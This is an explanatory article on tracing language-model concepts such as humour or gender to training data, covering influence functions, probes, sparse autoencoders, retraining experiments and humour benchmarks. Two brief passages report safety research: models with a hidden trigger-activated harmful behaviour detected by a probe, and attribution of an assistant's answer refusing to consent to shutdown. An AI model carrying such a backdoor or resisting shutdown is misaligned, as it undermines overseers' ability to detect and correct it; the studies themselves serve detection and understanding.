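# Tracing a Language Model's Concepts, Such as Humour or Gender, to Its Training Data

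## What it means to trace a concept to training data

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are fitted to a very large body of text during training. Training data attribution is the attempt to work out which parts of that text account for what the trained model does.

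Researchers often try to trace a single output to training data, such as a sentence naming the capital of Poland. They can also try to trace a concept, which is a category or property, such as being a joke or being female, that a model may represent and use across many inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable from one context to another, and adds that it need not match any category people have a word for. A sentence may have a near copy somewhere in the training text, whereas the evidence about "female" is spread across an enormous number of pages, none of which is a copy of the concept.

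### The stages of training

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training. The model processes a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that follows. The loss on the passage is a number that is high when those probabilities are low. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of passages, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch.

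The Allen Institute for AI released the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens selected for code, mathematics and question answering, then on 50 or 100 billion tokens that emphasise long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave as an assistant.

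Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Fine-tuning trains it on example answers with the same next-token loss as pretraining. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this step as eliciting and formatting abilities more than adding new ones. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's outputs, a reward model is trained to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning can also use a reward that a program checks, such as whether code passes its tests. Olmo 3's reasoning models were trained on example answers,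 then on preference pairs, and then by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

All this makes a concept's source harder to find. During reinforcement learning the model trains on its own outputs, so a habit it acquires then may come from the prompts and the reward rule rather than from any document. The stages also overlap in content. Olmo 3's developers put instructions and worked reasoning into the base model's training to prepare for post-training, so the stage at which a behaviour first appears may not be the stage that taught it. Much of the training text may also be machine-generated. The K2 Team reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that it produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training a family of open models, the largest of which trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Tracing a concept to a synthetic document still leaves the question of where the document's generator got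 it.

### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoder features

While a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In the 7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, the activation has 4,096 entries at each of 36 layers. Individual neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions that represent concepts instead. A direction is a fixed vector φ in the space of activations. The product φ⊤h measures how far an activation h points along φ, and researchers use it to estimate how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation. It holds in many documented cases but fails in others, where the representation is curved or spread over several interacting subspaces.

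There are several ways to find a direction. The simplest is to average the activations on jokes, average them on other text, and subtract. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations; if it is linear, its weights give a direction. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large stock of directions, usually several times more than the activation has entries, and rebuilds each activation h as a sum of a few of them. Its training minimises

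$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where z lists how active each direction is, D(z) is the rebuilt activation, and λ sets the penalty for using many directions at once. The directions are the sparse autoencoder's features. They arrive without names. A person or another model inspects the texts that activate a feature most and decides what it stands for.

A probe may find a direction for a concept that the model never uses. A probe for jokes may be detecting something that merely accompanies jokes in the sample, such as a question followed by a very short answer. The information may also be left over from earlier layers and unused by later ones. A flexible enough probe can also fit noise, so careful studies train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

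Barez and colleagues recount a case that shows how easy it can be to find a readable direction. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on. They took activations on a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and computed the difference. This direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance), although none of the text used to build it contained the trigger or the behaviour. They attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would separate them. The direction therefore works very well as an alarm, but its accuracy gives little reason to think the model uses it in its own computation.

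To find out, researchers intervene. Amnesic probing removes the part of the activation that lies along a probe's direction w, replacing h with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

and measures whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Activation patching copies the component along w from one input into the processing of another and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. A clear effect is evidence of use. A null result is less informative, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. For attribution the distinction has a practical consequence: the training source of an unused direction explains why a researcher can read the concept off, and may explain nothing about what the model does with it.

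### Resemblance, gradients and counterfactuals

The claim that a model's concept of a joke came from a certain set of humour websites can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. It can mean that the websites resemble the concept, that training on them pushed the model towards it, according to a gradient estimate, or that the model would lack the concept without them.

Researchers support a resemblance claim by searching the training data for similar text. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, finds pages that share words with a joke. OLMoTrace, a tool for Olmo models, looks for the longest stretches of an output that occur word for word in trillions of tokens of training text. Given a model's short biography of Celine Dion, it returned fragments about her birthplace and her Eurovision win. Similarity can also be measured in the model's own representations. *Scaling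 Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this approach and explicitly makes no claim about training influence. Resemblance is useful for detecting copied passages, finding test questions that leaked into the training set, and listing pages that may have taught the model the concept. It cannot distinguish a page that taught the concept from one the model didn't need.

A gradient claim rests on how training moves the parameters. One step of size η on a passage z changes the loss on some other text q by approximately

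$$-\eta\, \nabla L(q)^\top \nabla L(z).$$

If the two gradients point the same way, training on z improves the prediction of q, even if the texts share no words. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applies a refined version of this idea to an answer in which an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the highest-scoring training passages shared phrases with the answer but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

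Researchers can use such scores to rank a large corpus and decide what to inspect or filter, but it is less clear what the scores mean. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, found that gradients of different benchmarks aligned well when the benchmarks shared an answer format (a cosine near 0.4, corrected for noise) and not at all when the same benchmarks appeared in different formats. A page of riddles might therefore score highly for humour because of its question-and-answer layout. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared twelve attribution methods from four families and found only moderate agreement on what matters, even within a family.

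A counterfactual claim is about the model that the same recipe would produce from the same corpus without the documents in question, and someone has to train that model before it can be examined. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind, in which O'Brien and colleagues (2026) filtered unwanted knowledge out of a corpus and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models did not acquire that knowledge. Removing documents and retraining can also check a gradient ranking. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, corrupted training examples replaced Italy with Canada, so that a model would place the cheese caciocavallo in Canada. The developers removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each such entity and retrained. Errors fell further when attribution methods picked the examples than when simpler baselines did.

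An attribution is faithful if retraining the model without the attributed data would change the concept. Only a faithful attribution can support a prediction about the effect of filtering, or a claim that certain text is responsible for a model's habit. Faithfulness always depends on the training recipe and the rest of the corpus, because a document that matters in one corpus may be redundant in another.

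Retraining a model without certain examples to measure their effect is expensive. A single training run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Even with the small GPT-2 model and 1,024 training sequences, *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing fifty single examples, because it had to repeat each removal with fifty random seeds. A formula that could estimate these effects without retraining is therefore appealing.

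### The influence function

An influence function estimates how a measured quantity would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. In the notation of Grosse and colleagues, lightly simplified, it is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*).$$

Here θ is the list of all parameters, and θ\* is the list of their values at the end of training. L(z, θ) is the loss on the training example z. The measured quantity is f, such as the log-probability of a particular answer or the reading along an internal direction. A later section discusses how to choose it. ∇θ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the whole product is a single number. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss over all N examples, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The Hessian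 describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

The gradient of the average loss is zero at its minimum, θ\*. Giving z a small extra weight ε changes the gradient there to ε∇L(z, θ\*). To make the gradient zero again, the parameters must move by an amount Δ that satisfies, to first order, HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ\*) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ\*). Multiplying Δ by the gradient of f gives the change in the measured quantity. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −𝓘f(z)/N.

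For a complete example, suppose ten numbers have a mean of 5 and one of them is 14. "Training" finds the θ that minimises the average of the losses ½(z − θ)² over the numbers z. This is the mean, so θ\* = 5. The measured quantity is also the mean, f(θ) = θ, whose gradient is 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so H = 1. The gradient of the loss on the value 14 is 5 − 14 = −9. The influence of that value is therefore −1 × 1 × (−9) = 9, and the predicted effect of removing it is −9/10 = −0.9.

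The ten numbers sum to 50. Without the 14, the other nine sum to 36 and their mean is 4, so the exact change in the mean is −1. The influence function's estimate differs because the mean follows the curve (5 + 14ε)/(1 + ε) as the weight changes, while the estimate follows the tangent to that curve at ε = 0. With N numbers, the exact change would be −9/(N − 1) and the estimate −9/N, so for a million numbers the two would hardly differ.

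The sign of published scores varies between papers. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which tests influence functions on models retrained without a known source, drops the minus sign because it scores the effect of removing data instead of giving it more weight. The Hessian, H, has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so nobody computes it for a large model, and every study uses an approximation. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its block of H with two small factors. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this means storing about 34 million numbers instead of some 280 trillion. EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's result but requires more computation, and TrackStar builds its approximation from compressed gradients.

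### Assumptions that large networks break

The mean meets every condition the derivation needs, because the average loss has a single lowest point, the curvature there is positive, and any sensible procedure ends at 5. None of these conditions carries over to a large network.

Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting, so the final gradient is not zero. The curvature is also not positive in every direction. If a network has more parameters than its data can determine, the loss is flat in some directions and H has no inverse. Away from a minimum, the loss can curve downwards. The formula also treats the final parameters as a fixed function of the data, but random starting values and batch order make each run on the same corpus produce a different model.

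Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, took apart the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining. They found five contributions:

- Retraining normally starts from random parameters, while the estimate concerns changes around the finished ones.
- Practitioners add a damping term λ so that the matrix has an inverse, and this penalises any large move.
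- If training stopped early, part of what retraining from the finished parameters changes is simply the effect of training for longer.
- The tangent replaces the curve, as in the example of the mean.
- Numerical solvers find the inverse only approximately.

The starting point, the damping and the early stopping accounted for most of the gap. In most networks, the tangent and the solver contributed at most a tenth as much. So the estimators were fairly accurately computing a quantity other than the outcome of retraining. Bae and colleagues named this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. It describes what happens if one changes the weight of one example while keeping the model's parameters and its predictions on the training set close to those of the finished model. In the formula, G + λI replaces H, where G is a version of the Hessian that never has negative curvature and I is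 the identity matrix.

This is a serious restriction for concepts. If a model's concept of a joke formed early in pre-training, the estimate describes how one more page would adjust the existing concept, which is only indirect evidence about how it formed. Grosse and colleagues likewise expect their own method to miss the formation of complex circuits and large rearrangements of a model's representations.

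*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run, whose result depends on the random seed, as a draw from a distribution of possible models. It defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is left out. In a toy regression, removing one data point barely moved the mean prediction but sharply increased the spread of predictions across runs, which an attribution based on averages would have missed. On this view, influence functions match the effects of removing single examples poorly partly because of noise, since removing one document among millions shifts the distribution far less than changing the seed shifts a single model.

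They also prove that influence functions arise as the limit of differentiating through the whole training run, without the usual requirement that the loss have a single minimum. This is a better justification than the classical one, but it still assumes long training that settles into a minimum. Their experiments use small networks on tasks such as predicting the strength of concrete, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to language models. Retraining tests can handle noise more simply, by training several models with the suspected source and several without it, then comparing the groups.

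### Redundant sources

Suppose a thousand texts in a corpus are each enough to teach a model what a knock-knock joke is. If any one is missing, the model still learns the concept from the other 999. The measured effect of each text is therefore zero, and so is the sum of the thousand effects, but a model trained on none of them would lack the concept. Scores that measure the effect of removing a single example, even perfectly accurate ones, would not identify these texts as the cause.

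More elaborate methods of scoring single examples do not necessarily help. Ilyas and colleagues (2022) proposed retraining on many random subsets of the data and fitting a regression that gives each example a coefficient. If each subset is a random half of the corpus, the chance that it contains none of the thousand texts is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Every retrained model would learn the joke, so the regression would have no variation to explain. Influence functions have a related problem. If the finished model already predicts all thousand texts well, their loss gradients, and therefore their scores, are likely to be small.

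The usual shortcut is to score examples individually, add up the scores and treat the highest-scoring examples as the responsible group. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this ignores all interactions between examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) gives evidence that these interactions matter in practice. Its benchmark uses invented facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them, and varies how many documents state each fact. Attribution methods performed worse when more documents stated the same fact. Barez and colleagues cite a different kind of interaction from Borkar and colleagues (2025), who found that deleting some personal information from a training set could make a model memorise more of what was left.

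Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of work by Grosse and colleagues, reports that a small fraction of the training data accounts for most of the influence on a typical output, yet any single passage contributes very little. The direct solution is to remove groups of examples. *GUDA* (2026), which concerns image generators, defines the influence of a group, such as all pictures in one artistic style, by comparing the full model with one trained on everything else. For a concept in a language model, the hard part is deciding what belongs to the group. With gender, any page containing "she" or "his" is a candidate. A model may also learn a concept from text that contains no instance of it, which a filter for instances would miss.

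If a model still learns a concept after researchers remove certain documents from its training data, either those documents were not a source of the concept or other documents took their place. Removing more documents until the model no longer learns the concept can distinguish these cases, provided the filter has not removed so much text that the model is worse at everything. Researchers can also start with a corpus that lacks the concept and add the documents back. If the model then learns the concept, the documents are enough to teach it, though a model trained on the full corpus may still have learned it from something else.

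## Humour: what would count as a model understanding it

Before researchers can filter a concept's sources out of a corpus, they have to decide what the concept is. This is hard for humour because three properties usually occur together: the form of a joke, a comic device such as a pun, and being funny, which depends on the reader. "Why was the math book sad? Because it had too many problems" has the form and the device, but few adults would laugh at it. A direction inside a model might correspond to any one of these properties, and the model may have learned each from largely different text.

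### Four theories and one pun

*Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of how computers generate and explain humour, sets out four theories of what makes something funny. The theories give different explanations of a pun used in *Pun Unintended* (Zangari, Marcuzzo and colleagues, 2025), a study of pun detection: "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon."

Incongruity theory, which Kant and Schopenhauer supported, explains humour as a clash with expectation. Later theorists added a resolution, in which the reader finds an interpretation that makes sense of the clash. Here the reader expects a verb after "tendency to" and meets the noun "dragon". Said aloud, it sounds like "drag on", which is what long tales do, and "dragon" still suits a fairy tale. To represent the humour on this account, a model would need to represent both expressions, their similar sound, and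 how the sentence supports each one.

Superiority theory, which goes back to Plato and Hobbes, treats laughter as enjoyment of somebody else's inferiority. The pun would then need a victim, presumably the storyteller who goes on too long, and the model would have to represent a target and the speaker's superiority to it. Relief theory, in the versions of Spencer and Freud, treats laughter as a release of pent-up nervous energy. Here that energy would most plausibly come from the boredom of a listener too polite to complain, so the model would have to represent a suppressed feeling and its release. Both readings are strained, since these theories fit insults and dirty jokes much better than wordplay.

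Benign violation theory, which McGraw and Warren proposed in 2010, holds that something is funny when it breaks a norm and is harmless at the same time. A pun, for example, breaks a rule of language but hurts nobody. To understand a joke on this account, a model would need to represent the norm, the violation and the fact that the violation is harmless.

Loakman and colleagues note that superiority and relief are hard to express in computational terms, so systems based on theory mostly use incongruity. That choice is one of convenience, and incongruity does not predict laughter very well. De Ponte (2026), in *Jokes Aside*, tested it with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or phrase. He measured how closely a joke's key expression fits each of its two meanings, how far apart the meanings are, and how evenly the expression fits both. On 521 jokes of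 the form "I like my X like I like my Y, Z", his best classifier predicted the audience's star rating 57.1% of the time. An older classifier that relied mostly on word frequencies was right 61.5% of the time. On ordinary puns his best result was 51.1%. Jokes whose two meanings fitted equally well did tend to get higher ratings, so De Ponte suggests that this balance may be necessary for humour but not sufficient. A direction in a model that represents double meaning would therefore be a poor substitute for one that represents funniness.

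### Telling jokes from near-jokes

Sorting examples is the simplest test of whether a model understands a concept, but also the easiest to pass without understanding it. *Decoders Laugh as Loud as Encoders* (2025) fine-tuned several language models to sort sentences into five types of humour or none, and found that two different model designs did equally well. But the absurd jokes came mainly from politics, and sentence length varied between categories, as the paper acknowledges, so a model could have done much of the sorting by topic and length. For this reason, *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on memes and cartoons, regards correct labels as weak evidence of understanding.

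Testing models on near-jokes makes the shortcut harder to use. Zangari and colleagues noticed that stock phrases predicted puns in a widely used benchmark. Of 173 test sentences with one of six common patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest", 171 were puns. They therefore built a set of 1,200 sentences in which each pattern appears equally often with and without a pun. The set includes "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" and a version that ends in "chaotic" instead. Across the seven models tested, precision, the share of sentences labelled as puns that really are puns, fell by 15 to 21 percentage points (the paper's text gives the drop as 16–23%), though the models also missed fewer real puns than before. Pun-like wording made the models more likely to label a sentence as a pun. Judging from the figures, they mislabelled between about a fifth and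 a half of the sentences without one, depending on the model.

A second set spoiled real puns by replacing the crucial word. In the pun about fairy tales, for example, it was replaced with "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". GPT-4o, the best model overall, correctly rejected only 33% of the sentences with sound-alike nonsense such as "brag gone" as puns, and no more than 59% for any type of replacement. On unrelated sentences with no pun, every model was right more than 80% of the time.

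These errors have a charitable reading. A person who meets "brag gone" may work out the intended pun and call the result a bad pun, and Zangari and colleagues suspect that the models repair the sentence similarly. Such a model would have identified the pun's mechanism but missed that the text no longer contains it, which is different from lacking the concept of a pun. Zangari and colleagues also concede that judgements about puns are subjective and that language experts did not fully validate the data. The charitable reading is less convincing for "tick", which neither sounds like the original word nor means the same thing. GPT-4o still accepted at least 41% of the sentences with a random word in that position.

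When the prompt required the models to name the two words behind the pun, their precision on the stock-phrase sentences rose by 9.8%. Some of the failure therefore comes from what a model does by default, and a single yes-or-no question will underestimate what it can do.

### Explaining why a joke works

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has argued that explanation is the better test: "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand." Loakman and colleagues, who quote him, add that a system may guess a label correctly but is very unlikely to produce a coherent analysis of a joke by accident. Explanations can also be graded fairly strictly. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, a 2025 benchmark of cartoon captions, checks whether a model's explanation contains elements that annotators marked in advance.

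A model may explain jokes that don't exist. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, found that ChatGPT explained valid jokes accurately but made up explanations for invalid ones. To study this kind of error in more detail, Zangari and colleagues had five native English speakers examine 80 wrong answers from each of three models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80, the sentence did not support one of the meanings the model gave, and in 50 the two words were not similar enough to make a pun. Only nine gave a word a meaning it does not have, so GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly about context and sound rather than vocabulary.

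Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this worry into a general argument about tests. Let 𝒳 be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns each text a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it is not, and f\* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way. If F_h is the set of interpretations people actually have, a keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which

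$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the concept, which is why short exams work. This inference fails for a language model if it can interpret the concept in ways no person does, because one of those interpretations could match the correct one, f\*, on every keystone question and differ elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages in the Potemkin story.

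The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, taking a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the failure rate was 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for generating them and 0.40 for editing them. The researchers rescaled the classification figure so that guessing would score 1, so 0.55 means wrong answers on a little over a quarter of the questions.

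The weakest premise in this argument is that a person who can define a concept understands it. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in somebody's account of a quarrel, so a definition may not be a keystone even for humans. The failure rates alone do not establish that models misunderstand in ways no person does. GPT-4o's attempt at an ABAB rhyme is harder to dismiss. It explained the scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme. No single mistaken idea of rhyme would produce all three answers. A test of humour should therefore pair explanation with use. A model that can explain the dragon pun should also reject the version with "tick" and be able to fix it.

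### Making new jokes

The best-known evidence on joke production is now old. In early 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, in ten different wordings, and received 1,008. Over 90% were the same 25 jokes, all already circulating on the web. Four of them, about a scarecrow, a tomato, a maths book and atoms, made up about half the total. Some of the others combined parts of existing jokes. In one, a man puts his money in the blender because he wants to make time fly. In the originals, he puts money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash, or a watch in the blender because he wants to make time fly. The combined version keeps the form of a joke but loses the connection between the action and the reason that made each original work.

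Repeating jokes is weaker evidence against understanding than the splices are. Most people who enjoy jokes retell old ones and could not write a good new one on request. A chat model given a bland request may also return its most probable answer, even if it could produce others. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked for a joke about physics students, ChatGPT told one about lab partners who broke up because they had no chemistry. The joke works, though it was probably adapted from an existing one.

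Loakman and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty, which is that training maximises the probability of text, while a joke depends on something unexpected. This is a real problem for a model writing a new joke, but less of one for a model learning to recognise jokes, because it is the reader who needs to be surprised. A model trained on the scarecrow joke many times can assign a high probability to "outstanding in his field" and still have learned that the phrase has two meanings. That high probability would also explain why models produce old jokes so easily.

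Later work found other failures. *A good pun is its own reword* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) described "lazy pun generation", in which a model spells out both meanings, as in a sentence about a sailor whose pay was docked because he struggled to dock on time. *HumorGen* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's reasoning tended to explain its jokes instead of telling them. The project also fine-tuned a model on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, and the model's rating fell from 1,084 to 653. The paper's explanation is that the jokes were written for live delivery. So training only on professional jokes can still make a model worse at written ones, and "jokes" may be too coarse a category for attribution.

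### Unfamiliar forms and the strongest 2026 result

Someone who has the concept of a joke can recognise one in a form they have not met before. Zangari and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on the usual pun benchmark, where it reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 92.5%. It scored 64.0% on 128 newly collected puns and their non-pun rewrites. The chat models they tested generally reached about 80% on the new puns with their best prompts. But puns circulate online in many versions, so a large model may have seen similar ones in training. Without a searchable training corpus, no one can be sure whether the test measures recognition of unfamiliar forms.

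The strongest 2026 result on judging jokes comes from a 72-billion-parameter model trained on the *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that processes images and text, in three stages. First, they continued its pre-training on guides, interviews and editorial analyses about caption writing, mixed with general text. Next, they trained it on worked examples of reasoning that identify what is odd in a cartoon and how a caption resolves it. DeepSeek-R1 generated these examples and GPT-4o rephrased them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the right caption and for reasoning that another model judged well grounded in the image and well phrased.

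The results below are accuracies in per cent. In matching, the model must pick which of five captions belongs to a cartoon. In ranking, it must pick which of two captions the crowd preferred. The last two columns show results for harder versions of ranking, which pair captions from particular places in the crowd's ranked list.

| | Matching | Ranking | Top 10 v. about 1,000th | 30s v. 300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
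| Original 72B model | 56.00 | 55.58 | 53.71 | 50.29 |
| After all three stages | 69.33 | 76.10 | 62.57 | 50.86 |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 83.33 | 62.85 | 69.05 | 54.57 |
| Non-experts | 53.03 | 65.61 | 54.70 | 52.27 |
| One expert | 100.00 | 100.00 | 60.00 | 40.00 |

In standard ranking, the trained model beat non-experts and every other model tested. On the hardest split, it scored at chance, and everyone else scored roughly at chance too. The professional captionist scored below chance there, despite a perfect score on the standard tasks. A funniness score always measures agreement with a particular audience, and Vural and colleagues attribute the captionist's result to a difference in taste, since experts value originality and crowds prefer what is accessible.

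The 7-billion-parameter version is more informative about sources because the researchers tried its training stages separately. Further pre-training alone, on caption-writing texts that discuss humour at length, lowered matching from 42.67% to 41.00% and ranking from 55.06% to 51.69%. The reasoning examples alone raised them to 47.00% and 56.88%, and reinforcement learning alone to 56.67% and 58.96%. All three together gave 59.67% and 64.42%. Vural and colleagues call the reasoning examples the main source of improvement, but reinforcement learning alone produced larger gains on both tasks. The model had already learned something about jokes in its initial pre-training, and the experiment cannot show where that came from.

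The small model also improved on a different kind of cartoon, with two contrasting panels and no *New Yorker* captions. Accuracy rose from 43.19% to 74.90% on one task and from 29.11% to 63.32% on another. Some of this could be because the model got better at answering multiple-choice questions about images, but the improvement is hard to explain if the model had only memorised the magazine's style.

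By 2026, a specially trained open model could judge captions better than untrained people, and a general model from 2025 was already better at matching captions to cartoons. The models that failed on damaged puns and on applying definitions were released in 2024 and early 2025, so their failures are poor evidence of what the leading systems of late 2026 cannot do. The failures are still good evidence that a model can pass one test of a concept and fail another.

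### An internal state that is used and can misfire

All these tests measure a model's answers, which it could reach in several ways. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises her view as three conditions. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property.

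For puns, the first condition is met if a direction separates "dragon" from "tick" in the fairy-tale sentence. The second is met if removing that direction changes how the model responds to the pun. The third could be met, for example, if the direction activates on "brag gone" by mistake and the model then treats the sentence as a pun.

Showing that a model's activations contain information about humour is usually easier than showing that the model uses it. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, a 2025 survey, describes work that detected humour from a language model's hidden activations with competitive accuracy and no fine-tuning. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares two probes for different behavioural traits that fitted their labels almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792, where 1 is a perfect fit).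 Adding the second probe's direction to the activations changed the model's behaviour as intended, but adding the first probe's direction had no effect.

Philosophers disagree about whether a representation must be able to misfire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) supports this condition with Fred Dretske's account of information, on which nothing can carry false information. A state that only carries information about humour, as smoke does about fire, therefore cannot be wrong about it, but a representation of humour should be able to be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. This second objection matters more here, because a state the model uses to answer "Is this a pun?" may play no part when it writes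 one. An attribution for the first task would then be little guide to the second.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a broader standard. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections at three levels: concepts that unite varied instances, facts that link concepts, and principles that unify many facts. Their main example of the concept level is a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text claiming to be the bridge.

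A humour feature that met this standard would respond to puns, irony and cartoons but only weakly to serious riddles, and amplifying it would make the model joke. Models have features for fairly abstract categories. Beckmann and Queloz mention one for transport infrastructure that responds to ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. But a model might have separate features for wordplay, mockery and a comic tone instead of a single one for humour.

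They also stress that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with crude ones in the same model. A model may work out a double meaning and also react to the phrase "Old bankers never die". The two mechanisms could come from quite different training data, and a direction computed by contrasting jokes with ordinary text would probably mix them.

On one view that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, an internal state represents whatever it has the function of representing, and it acquires that function because training selected it for certain effects. Suppose a state activates on a feeble remark that people politely laugh at. That activation would be correct if the state formed because it helped the model predict "haha" in the next message, but an error if the state formed to detect double meanings. This view further complicates attribution, because it implies that researchers cannot fully settle what a state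 represents until they know something about the training that produced it.

### Which texts to look for

Each definition points to a different part of the corpus. If the concept is the form of a joke, the obvious sources are joke lists and forums. rJokes, one of the collections De Ponte used, has more than 550,000 jokes from eleven years of a single Reddit forum. ChatGPT's 25 favourite jokes probably came from pages like these, though the concept may have come from elsewhere.

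To understand a sound-based pun, a model has to learn, for example, that "dragon" and "drag on" sound alike, but the written tokens it trains on often don't show this. Loakman and colleagues report that models have more trouble writing such puns than puns on one word with two meanings. A model could learn which words sound alike from rhyming verse, song lyrics, pronunciation guides or common misspellings. These texts need not contain any puns, so a filter for jokes would leave them in the training data.

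Fiction is a more likely source for a model's concept of irony, because a novel can show readers the gap between what a character says and what is true. For what audiences find funny, the relevant data are their reactions, such as "haha" and "lol" in chat logs or votes on a forum. Preference training may also matter in a chat model whose developer rewards a playful manner. These are all hypotheses, since no published experiment appears to have compared these sources by retraining a model.

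The nearest attempt is *This joke is [MASK]* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise humour in texts, many of them about gender. People had labelled each text as humorous or not and rated its offensiveness on a scale up to 5. The researchers then used influence functions to find, for each of 50 test texts, the training examples that most influenced the model's prediction. With ordinary fine-tuning, the ten most influential examples had an average offence rating of 1.39 when the test text was humorous and 0.45 when it was not. The average over all the training examples was 0.64. Li and colleagues concluded that models can rely on offence to recognise humour, which would fit superiority theory well.

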